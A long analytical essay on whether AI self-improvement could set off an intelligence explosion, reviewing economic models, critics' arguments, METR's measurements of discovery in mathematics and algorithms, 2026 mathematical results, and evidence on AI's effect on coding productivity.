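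In the 100-day project, AI took over half the work and never learned to do the rest. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI models what happens if AI keeps learning to do more of the work. In the model, research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can do a share α of them, and people concentrate on the rest. The number of chips and the number of human researchers, L, stay fixed.

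Even with unlimited AI labour, total research in this model can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ now describes how easily more work on one research task can make up for less work on another. If σ is zero and AI can do half the tasks, the limit is twice what the people could do alone, as in the 100-day project. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which raises the limit to about 6 times. Once AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

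Research can therefore keep accelerating only if the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking quickly, but that isn't enough. Suppose AI learns to do nearly everything but never needs less compute to run. The company's chips can then support only a fixed number of AI workers, spread over more and more tasks. A fixed workforce makes slower progress as ideas get harder to find, no matter how many kinds of task it can do.

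This gives two conditions for an explosion:

- **Efficiency:** λη/β > 1
- **Capability:** λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

When the level of AI technology rises by 1%, AI does η% more work per unit of computing, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The condition for efficiency is r > 1, applied to the computing needed to run AI. The smaller of η and μ determines whether progress accelerates in the long run, so even very fast progress in capability can't make up for slow progress in efficiency. An explosion depends on how quickly the human share of tasks shrinks, so it can happen even if AI never takes over every task.

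Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the capability number from METR's time horizon:

1. The time that skilled people took over 96 of METR's tasks shows how much work is in long tasks and how much is in short ones. From this, each doubling of the time horizon would let AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people.
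2. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is a continuously compounded growth rate of 1.93 a year.
3. Better software accounts for about 46% of that growth. The rest came from more computing power, which would not grow in a software explosion.

The capability returns are then

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 before rounding. The 1.31 describes the spread of task lengths, and 0.86 is the growth rate of research staff. The efficiency returns are only 1.07, so efficiency is barely above the threshold while capability is far above it. If efficiency had grown about 6% more slowly, the central estimate would be no explosion.

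Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that cover the published evidence.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither condition holds | 7% |

The paper warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the data are noisy and come from past AI development. The more reliable result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it was the lower of the two numbers in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

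The capability estimate is fairly robust to an error in one input. Setting σ to zero lowers it from 3.45 to about 1.35, and instead using the lowest value in the range for the spread of task lengths lowers it to about 1.4. But making both changes lowers it to about 0.5.

A bigger worry is that the method measures a task's difficulty for AI by its length. Choosing which experiment to run may take an expert ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. If AI never learned to do the hardest 5% of research, research would be capped at 20 times the human level if σ were zero, which would end an explosion early. If σ were 0.61, the cap would be more than 2,000 times the human level, leaving room for an enormous explosion.

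Tadepalli's model also has omissions that could change the answer. It counts only the chips that run AI researchers, so a shortage of computing for experiments or training can't slow research in the model, which makes an explosion look easier. On the other hand, the model does not cover full automation, and it would treat AI becoming much better than people at choosing research directions as only a gain in efficiency.

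### Time to train new models

Training a leading model can take three months or more, so AIs doing research may have to wait that long before their best discoveries make them smarter. This limits how many rounds of self-improvement fit into a year, but not how much each round achieves.

Ord separates the time one round of improvement takes from the time AI needs to become twice as good. If each round takes three months and doubles the efficiency of the software, efficiency rises 16-fold in a year. If each round quadruples efficiency, the doubling time is only six weeks, and efficiency rises 256-fold in a year. AI can therefore improve very fast even if every new model takes months to train, provided each model is enough of an improvement on the last. Whether the improvements would stay that large depends on the returns to research.

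Companies could also shorten the rounds by using a better training method to save time rather than to improve the model. Forethought considered AI that repeatedly speeds up its own training this way. Ord expects rounds to have a minimum length, but rounds that short would still allow a great deal of progress.

For example, suppose the first round takes three months and each later one is 10% shorter. With no minimum length, infinitely many rounds would fit into 30 months. If every round must take at least a month, only 20 fit. But if each round doubles the software's efficiency, 20 rounds would still make it about a million times more efficient, unless it reaches its limits first.

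Training time would matter more if researchers could judge a new idea only by training a full-sized model with it. Each test would then take months and use most of their chips, so the limits on training time and on experiments would make each other worse.

### Lambert: self-improvement with losses

Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects many small losses to slow AI research down, instead of any single limit. He agrees that AI is already changing how companies build models, and that very large social changes will follow within a few years. But he thinks that runaway self-improvement requires three things:

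- AI can keep improving itself without outside help.
- Each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last.
- The process doesn't lose efficiency as it continues.

He thinks friction will undermine all three, and that in hindsight progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential.

Lambert's most specific argument is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. AI agents are good at improving a single score, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. But a model with a better score isn't always more useful, and the best researchers are the ones who get many improvements to work together. He says that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the difficulty is gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at other things.

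Lambert is familiar with the work, but he offers little data for these judgements. He notes that patents per person peaked between 1850 and 1900, which is very little evidence about research done by machines. He is right that using more agents leads to more repetition, but Jones's equation already allows for this with λ, and Lambert doesn't estimate how large the losses are.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) takes the opposite view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. In passages quoted by Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI is already unusually good. He says both reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and both produce results that a computer can check.

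One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is turning vague goals into scores that an AI can't cheat. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that good scores already exist. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that real advances tend to help with many tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also generates images well. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programming problems, and are now useful in many other fields.

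Patel also answers the objection that progress depends on better data, which automated researchers may not be able to supply. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and better ways to generate artificial text. Human AI researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields, so automated ones might do it too.

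The dataset study is useful evidence against a shortage of human expertise, at least in that first stage. The examples of the transformer and reasoning models are weaker evidence, because Patel chose two of the most successful ideas in the field's history. They don't show how often an idea that improves one score helps with anything else, which is Lambert's concern.

### Naam: a loop that is too weak

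In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve much faster than nearly any other technology.

Some of his evidence is data that AI companies have published. OpenAI's use of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, rose 124-fold per researcher, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. OpenAI's models also needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their scores on coding tests had suggested. Anthropic has reported that better AI was key to maintaining its current pace of progress, which suggests that part of AI's help offsets the growing difficulty of the work.

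If the extra tokens caused all the extra experiments, each doubling of tokens produced only about 7% more experiments. But the number of experiments also depends on how many chips a company has, however good its AI is, and a count of experiments doesn't show whether AI helped researchers choose better ones. The figure is therefore better evidence that computing power for experiments is scarce than that AI labour achieves little.

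The estimate of 5 to 10 times is an extrapolation that Naam calls tentative. It uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures, about 9% against a required 15%, imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Much of the difference probably comes from how each measured AI's help. Cunningham and colleagues relied on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which may exaggerate the gains, while a count of experiments probably misses some of them.

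Both estimates also describe AI research that people still largely direct. Naam is right that full automation would not remove diminishing returns, but the loop should get stronger as AI takes over more of the work, and Cunningham and colleagues found that it had been getting stronger. An estimate of its strength in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to its strength in a fully automated laboratory.

Smith describes similar evidence from Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each further gain has cost more. They also conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't by itself rule one out.

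Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, asks whether huge numbers of AI agents could make up for a weak feedback loop. He finds that working in parallel lets agents solve many problems faster, but does much less to help them solve harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrank quickly and sometimes seemed to stop.

Naam then extends these curves to a billion agents and finds gains far below those that studies predicting an explosion assume. For comparison, with Davidson and Houlden's median value for parallel work, 100 agents achieve about 4 times as much as one, and a billion achieve about 500 times as much. Small experiments can test the figure for 100 agents, but neither side has much evidence about a billion, which is far beyond the scale of those experiments. Naam accepts that he has less data than he would like, and that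 better ways of dividing up problems could change the result.

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which many people credit to a large swarm of agents, shows that such swarms can contribute to very hard problems. But we don't know how far a hundred agents would have got with more time, so we can't tell whether the large swarm solved a problem that a smaller one couldn't, or only solved it sooner.

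Patel's reply relies less on the number of agents. He says AI already works about ten times as fast as people, and automated researchers would also work around the clock. But faster thinking doesn't make experiments finish sooner. The main limit may vary between companies. OpenAI's figures suggest a shortage of computing power for experiments, while METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic.

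## Has AI sped up discovery in mathematics and algorithms?

If AI speeds up discovery, dated public records should show the pace increasing at some point. In August 2026 METR looked for such increases in the public records it could find in three areas: software flaws, open problems in mathematics, and optimisation, which here means doing a fixed computation with less time or effort. It compared the pace before and after January 2026, which it treated as the most likely start of any effect from AI. It counted every discovery, whether or not AI was involved, because AI can also speed up discovery by helping people work faster. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

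Discoveries of software flaws rose most sharply. The developers of OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 security flaws in all of 2025 and 39 between January and early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. But according to the security company VulnCheck, while the number of known flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, the number that attackers had used rose only 10%. Attacks often come months after a flaw is disclosed, so the gap may narrow, but the number of discoveries can grow faster than their importance.

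In mathematics, too, the amount of output is a poor measure of progress. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server nearly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743, but we can tell little from that about how many of the papers matter. Lists of open problems are a better test, because mathematicians chose the problems before anyone knew which ones AI could solve. Ben Green, who works on number theory and combinatorics, has kept a list of about 100 since 2018. Mathematicians solved just under two of them a year from 2019 to 2025. Between January and August 2026, AI helped to solve one problem and half of a second, and three mathematicians solved another. That is about twice the old pace, but with numbers this small, the increase could easily be luck.

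Paul Erdős left a much longer list of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains online. By September 2026 the share that had been solved had risen from 35.5% to 47.2%, according to *Erdős problems in the AI era*, which tracks the list. It is hard to tell when each problem was solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of those years earlier and nobody had noticed. METR tried to date the solutions from the papers that Bloom cites. It found a rise in solutions in 2024, which it could not explain, and another in 2026, when many of the solutions came from AI. METR concluded that mathematics had probably sped up, though it could not say by how much.

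### Optimisation up to August 2026

METR found no clear acceleration in any of its seven records of optimisation.

| Record | What people try to improve | Progress | Part credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speed-run | Time to train a small language model to a fixed quality | 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes since May 2024 | Five contributions, mostly small |
| CIFAR-10 speed-run | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip | Latest record about 23% faster than the one before | The latest record |
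| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial solver for planning problems | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in 2022–2025 | None |
| MIPLIB | Best known answers to a library of planning problems | Largest waves of improvement in 2019–2020 | None stated |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | One change, worth 0.6% in speed |
| Hutter Prize | Compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 | None |
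| Matrix-multiplication exponent | Proved limit on the work needed to multiply large tables | 2.3737 in 2010 to 2.371339 in 2024 | None |

The AI contributions to nanoGPT were minor compared with the best human ones. In October 2024 people working on the speed-run invented Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which cut training time by 21%. Companies have since used it to train models with up to a trillion parameters. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes two AI contributions that saved about 1% each. One replaced slow loops with calls to a faster library, and the other merged two steps that the chip had been doing separately.

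These results puzzled METR, because in January 2026 a fairly simple AI system had improved the best known results on all five optimisation problems its makers reported trying. METR suggests several explanations. People may have spent far more on using AI to find software flaws than to find faster algorithms, or AI may be worse at finding faster algorithms. AI companies may keep their best improvements secret. Anthropic has deliberately limited how much its public model Claude Fable 5 helps people build leading language models, which could have slowed outsiders working on training speed.

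Secrecy can't explain Stockfish's steady gain of 50 points a year, however, because its developers publish every change. That steady rate is probably the best evidence in the table that cheap, capable coding AI had not transformed optimisation by August. The Gurobi figures can't show whether it had, because the company releases one version a year and the series ends before 2026.

### The results of autumn 2026

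The most important mathematical results came after METR's count ended. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It proved that they can, since a smooth outside force can drive the fluid's speed to infinity. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, or about a century of work for one agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with extensive help from AI, that the equations can break down even without an outside force.

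On 20 November, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with internal Claude models (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes how closely the prime numbers follow a simple pattern. On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere if sharp bends are allowed but not if every bend must be smooth. GeekRadar (2026, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*) reported that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

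Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven Millennium Prize problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven in 26 years before AI helped to solve two more in eleven weeks.

A handful of famous problems can't establish a rate, so djbinder counted solutions on a much longer list. djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, to avoid picking problems because AI had solved them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. No year in that period had more than four. The recent pace is more than 60 times the average for those years.

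The ranking measures how much attention a problem gets, which is only loosely related to its difficulty. Papers often mention a problem because other results depend on it or because it is old. If anything, this makes the count more impressive, since mathematicians had the most reason to work on these problems. A sixtyfold rise is also too large to disappear under any reasonable change to the ranking. METR's cautious assessment of mathematics is out of date.

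On 6 October OpenAI released solutions, some of them partial, to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined them four days later. OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. The release covered 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics.

OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, which made at least some progress on about 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. Companies rarely report failures, but these figures are useful because a company could make even a weak model look strong by trying enough problems and reporting only the successes. In August the newsletter Understanding AI had guessed that OpenAI's previous batch of results represented at most 1% to 5% of the problems it had tried. That guess covered a different set of problems, so comparing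 it with the later figures doesn't measure improvement.

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each solution cost between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, OpenAI spent between $1,100 and $11,000 for each result it published. That is much less than a mathematician's annual salary, and far less than the cost of the century of agent time that went into Navier–Stokes. Harder problems can evidently cost far more, even with AI.

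### Matrix multiplication

One record in METR's table, for multiplying matrices, changed completely after August. Matrices are the grids of numbers used in most AI computing.

The ordinary way to multiply two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 tables with 7 multiplications instead of 8. The same trick works on larger tables if each is cut into four blocks, and it can be used again to multiply the blocks. For tables with 1,024 rows and columns, ten rounds of this reduce the number of multiplications from 8^10, about 1.07 billion, to 7^10, about 282 million. In general the method needs about n^2.8074 operations.

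The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as a power of n, and the matrix-multiplication exponent, ω, is the smallest power that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because a method has to produce all n² entries of the answer. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

| Year | Best proved upper limit on ω |
|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 |
| 2010 | 2.3737 |
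| 2024 | 2.371339 |
| September 2026 | Below 2.258 (complex numbers) |
| October 2026 | 2.25 |

OpenAI's models lowered the limit on the exponent of matrix multiplication to 2.25 within weeks, according to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Earlier progress had looked like a case of diminishing returns. The limit fell by 0.0042 between 1990 and 2024, and at that pace it would have taken nearly a thousand years to reach 2.25. Several mathematicians later found their own proofs of the October result, and some extended it from complex numbers to every other number system that allows division.

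A record can improve slowly for decades and then jump if the slow progress came from refining one method and somebody finds a different one. Mathematicians had been refining much the same approach since the 1980s. The October proof started instead from how polynomials multiply.

None of this has made computers multiply tables faster. The methods behind the exponents near 2.37 have so much fixed overhead that they would save time only on tables too big for any real computer, and Maier doesn't expect the new result to change practical computing either. AI has had more effect on small tables, which matter because one can apply a fast method for small tables to blocks of a larger one, as Strassen did.

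Google DeepMind built AlphaTensor in 2022 to find ways to multiply two tables of numbers using fewer multiplications. It treated the search as a game for one player. The game starts with a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the multiplication of the two tables. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the array and corresponds to one multiplication in the finished method, so the player tries to reduce the array to zero in as few moves as possible. Strassen's trick, used twice, multiplies two 4 × 4 tables with 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that needs 47, but it works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0.

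AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is more general. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Applying this method repeatedly to blocks of larger tables gives an exponent of log 48 / log 4, or about 2.792. That is slightly better than Strassen's 2.807 but still well above 2.371, so METR's series for ω didn't change.

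AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Google's Gemini models. It found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. This made one important kernel (a small program that runs a single operation on the chip) 23% faster, but reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1%.

The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of training time. Making a program 1.23 times as fast cuts its running time by about 19%, and 19% of 5% is about 1%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. A company could find many such gains in different parts of its system, but each part takes up less of the total once it has been improved, so improving it again saves less. Saving 1% of a very expensive training run is still worthwhile. AlphaEvolve also recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power by improving how the company schedules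 jobs.

### When a theorem ends the returns

An improved algorithm lowers the upper limit on how much work a task needs. Proving a lower limit, an amount of work that no method can beat, is usually much harder because the proof has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

On 24 November OpenAI published such a proof for matrix multiplication. It shows that ω can't be less than 9/4, so ω is exactly 2.25. The proof supposes that a better method exists. Using that method repeatedly would shrink a certain kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate theorem sets a minimum size for these networks, so the better method can't exist. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, the project Go Check Yourself (2026) rebuilt the Lean version of the proof, which passed two separate proof checkers.

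The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found the lower limit more shocking than the value. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he writes that he had never expected such a proof to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous question in computer science. It asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

Research on the value of ω is now over, and adding AI researchers can't take it further. In economic models like Jones's, ideas get harder to find but never run out, whereas on this question there are none left to find. There may still be plenty of room for better practical methods. For two tables with 10,000 rows, roughly the size found inside large language models, the theorem shows that multiplying them takes at least 500 million multiplications. The ordinary method uses a trillion, or 2,000 times as many. Nobody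 knows how much of that gap a real computer could close, since it also has to move the numbers around. For tables with fewer than about 600 rows, the new limit is weaker than one that mathematicians already had.

The limit is much closer for the Fourier transform, which uses n measurements of a signal, such as a sound recording, to find how strong each frequency is. Computing it directly takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n, where log n is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. Medical scanners, mobile phones and audio software use the FFT.

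OpenAI's October release included a method that takes very slightly fewer than n log n operations. Aaronson gives the count as about n(log n)^0.9999999999999. If we take that exponent literally and ignore constants, the method saves about a hundredth of one operation for a billion measurements. Seven weeks later, OpenAI found a method that needs only about n√(log n) operations and proved that no method can need substantially fewer.

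The proof applies to linear circuits, the standard model for this question. As Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, a circuit starts with the n measurements. Each gate takes two available numbers, multiplies each by a constant the designer chooses, and adds the results. The circuit's size is its number of gates. The new method predicts nearly all of the results with a polynomial and then repairs the few that it gets wrong. The circuit stays small because the polynomial's degree grows only with the square root of the number of simple steps that make up the transform.

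For n = 2^30, or about a billion measurements, log n is 30 and its square root is about 5.5. Ignoring constants, the costs are:

| Method | Operations | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 1.2 × 10^18 | |
| FFT (1965) | 3.2 × 10^10 | 36 million times |
| The limit (2026) | 5.9 × 10^9 | 5.5 times |

The FFT therefore captured nearly all the available gain. The remaining factor of 5.5 is less than two and a half doublings of efficiency, and real programs may never achieve it, because the model allows constants of any size, which could cause large rounding errors, and ignores the time spent fetching numbers from memory, which is most of the running time in practice. Some faster methods also fall outside the theorem. For example, if a signal contains only a few frequencies, programs can already find them with far less work than a full transform.

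Davidson and Houlden had to guess how far AI software as a whole is from its limits. Algorithms for the Fourier transform are now known to be close to theirs, but nobody has proved a comparable limit for AI training, which is a much less strictly defined task than computing one fixed transform. A new kind of model can also avoid a compute-heavy operation altogether.

Progress has continued on at least some of these classic problems. The best methods for multiplying very long whole numbers, which are related to the FFT, took about n log n steps for numbers with n digits, and most experts thought this was the minimum. OpenAI's October release included a method that takes slightly fewer. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), David Harvey, who helped reach n log n in 2019, calls the new bound "utterly ridiculous" but plausible. No matching lower bound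 is known, so further improvement remains possible.

The same release improved many other algorithms in theory. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. One concerns the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. The new method takes about 2^(0.49n) steps for n numbers, compared with about 2^(0.5n) for the classic method from the 1970s. With 100 numbers, this halves the work at best. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected some once people understood the ideas behind them.

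### Lasting acceleration or a backlog?

The burst in mathematics could be the start of a permanently faster pace, or AI could clear a backlog of problems within its reach and then slow down. Even before AI could help much, Bloom hoped for a similar outcome with the Erdős problems, in which modern methods would solve the obscure ones and leave a core that marks the limits of human knowledge.

Cunningham and Shetty, both at METR, turn the second possibility into a simple model. People and robots pick apples from the same tree. The robots are cheap and quick, but they can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples still on the tree is

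h e^(−pH − qA) + (1 − h) e^(−pH)

where h is the share of apples that robots can reach, H and A are the amounts spent on people and on robots, and p and q are how quickly each finds apples for a given amount of money. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose robots can reach 40% of the apples and pick ten times as fast as people for the same money (h = 0.4, p = 0.1 and q = 1).

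| Amount spent | Apples left, robots only | Apples left, people only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 65% | 82% |
| 5 | 60% | 61% |
| 10 | 60% | 37% |
| 20 | 60% | 14% |

The robots are far ahead at first, but then they stop and the people overtake them. The cheapest plan is to spend about 1.8 on robots, the point at which another unit of money would do equally well on either, and the rest on people. From then on, the people pick the same fraction of the remaining apples each month as they would have without robots, so the robots bring progress forward once but don't speed it up afterwards.

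The models behind most forecasts of an intelligence explosion describe the state of a technology with a single number, so a 10% gain from tidying up code counts the same as a 10% gain from a deep new idea. The apple-picking model distinguishes the two, because only tidying up code uses up the easy gains. In that model, running a second copy of the same robot also achieves little. Cunningham and Shetty judged in spring 2026 that an AI agent could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional would in a week to a month, but that running the agent twice would not double the gain.

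The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on the code for training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together let the model reach its target about 11% faster. Karpathy had missed all of these improvements, but most were adjustments to existing settings.

The apple-picking model predicts that progress will come in jumps, because each new AI model can solve some problems that earlier ones couldn't, and progress then stalls until the next release. Terence Tao described the Erdős problems in these terms in early 2026, when AI had helped to solve about fifty of them and about six hundred remained. He thought the next big advance in AI models might help to solve a few more.

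On this account, the pace of discovery should fall between major releases, and most of the remaining unsolved problems should be ones the current models have already tried. If the acceleration is instead lasting, the pace should stay high even when the models don't change, and AI should do as well on newly posed problems as on old ones.

Some evidence from the autumn counts against the simplest version of the backlog idea, in which AI solves neglected problems that any expert could have solved with a free month. Experts had not neglected the 100 most-discussed problems. AI also did not mainly search for counterexamples, an obvious use of cheap labour. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that the share was 21% in OpenAI's October release.

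There may still be a subtler backlog of problems that could be solved with known techniques from distant fields. Human specialists know their own techniques well and most others poorly, so there may be thousands of these problems. According to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer found his favourite technique in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces a geometric object with a different kind of object from another field. An AI that has read widely across fields could work through such a backlog quickly, and the supply of problems would then shrink unless AI or people kept inventing new techniques. The November lower limits suggest that AI can invent them, since they rest on a new geometric way of assigning a "price" to a calculation, but two or three examples are too few to show how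 often it will.

The timing of the results is also weak evidence of lasting acceleration. Results kept coming from July to December with no visible lull, but OpenAI and Anthropic were improving their internal models throughout those months. A quick series of small jumps looks just like a steady climb, as Cunningham and Shetty point out, and outsiders don't know which version of a model solved which problem.

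Counting solutions on a fixed list will also become less useful. If the recent pace continued, the other 68 of djbinder's 100 problems would all be solved by the end of 2027, and the rate would then drop to zero even if AI were still improving. A fixed list can't show whether AI is good at finding the next questions worth asking. The best evidence would come from problems that mathematicians pose from now on, but some of those will be harder because AI has already solved the easier ones.

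Cunningham and Shetty also work out when the picking would sustain itself, in a version where the robots grow taller by eating the apples. Suppose ten new apples are within reach. If eating them makes the robots tall enough to reach twelve more, the harvest after that is 14.4, and the harvests keep growing. If eating the ten brings only 7.5 more within reach, the harvests shrink towards zero, and the robots pick 40 apples in all. Which happens depends on how much each apple adds to the robots' height and how densely apples grow just above their reach.

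Most of AI's 2026 discoveries in mathematics and algorithms do little to speed up AI development. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make the next model cheaper to train, and the new algorithms for matrices and Fourier transforms are not practical. The proofs could still help a little as training material, since a computer has checked many of them. Improvements to training itself would speed up AI development directly, but the public evidence for them is the nanoGPT and CIFAR-10 speed-runs, where METR saw no clear change of pace.

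OpenAI could already run a better test. Its model failed on more than 3,600 of the problems it tried for the October release. Running the same model on them again with ten times the computing power would show how many more it could solve. Running each later model on the same problems, with the same amount of computing power, would show how fast that number is growing.

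## Has AI sped up coding and AI research?

Most AI research happens inside companies, so its pace could have changed without affecting the public speed-runs. In 2025 the best evidence about AI's effect on such work was a single experiment on programmers. By November 2026 METR had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

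### A randomised trial of AI coding tools

In the first half of 2025, METR asked 16 experienced developers to supply 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

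The 19% figure applies to the tools of early 2025 and is a poor guide to agents that work alone for hours. The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more now, because much of the later evidence is people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, even for some of their tasks. If AI helps those developers more than others, their absence can make the trial underestimate the time it saves. Suppose AI halves the working time of 50 developers and does nothing for another 50, an average saving of 25%. If 40 of the developers it helps stay away, the trial would have 10 who gain and 50 who don't, and would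 find a saving of only 8%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. Some developers now ran several agents at once, so nobody could say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that the new data were unreliable and probably understated the speed-up. The follow-up therefore removed the main reason to think AI still slowed experienced programmers down, but it didn't provide a reliable estimate of AI's effect on their speed.

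### Code volume and self-reports

Anthropic's figures for 2026 look far more dramatic. By May, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared software. According to Anthropic, code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

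The 80% share doesn't measure speed. It could be just as high if engineers spent all the time Claude saved them on checking its code. The eightfold increase does show that something has changed, but Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may write longer code than a person would for the same job. When code is easier to produce, engineers also write programs that weren't worth the effort before, and these are less valuable on average.

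Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output. Kwa (2026) assumes that each line of new code is as good and as concise as the old ones, and under that assumption every standard economic model he tried gives an uplift above 2. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

In a simple version of the argument, researchers spend half their time on code. If they needed code and other work in fixed proportions, instant coding would at most double the code they produced, because the other work would take as long as before. They produced eight times as much code, so the proportions can't be fixed. If research output is instead the square root of the product of code and other work, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

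The uplift depends on what the extra code is worth. If a new line is worth half an old one, the same formula gives an uplift of 2, and if it is worth a quarter, 1.4. A commenter on Kwa's post suggests why new code might be worth less. When code is easier to write, a company can test more product ideas, but it may find good ones about as often as before.

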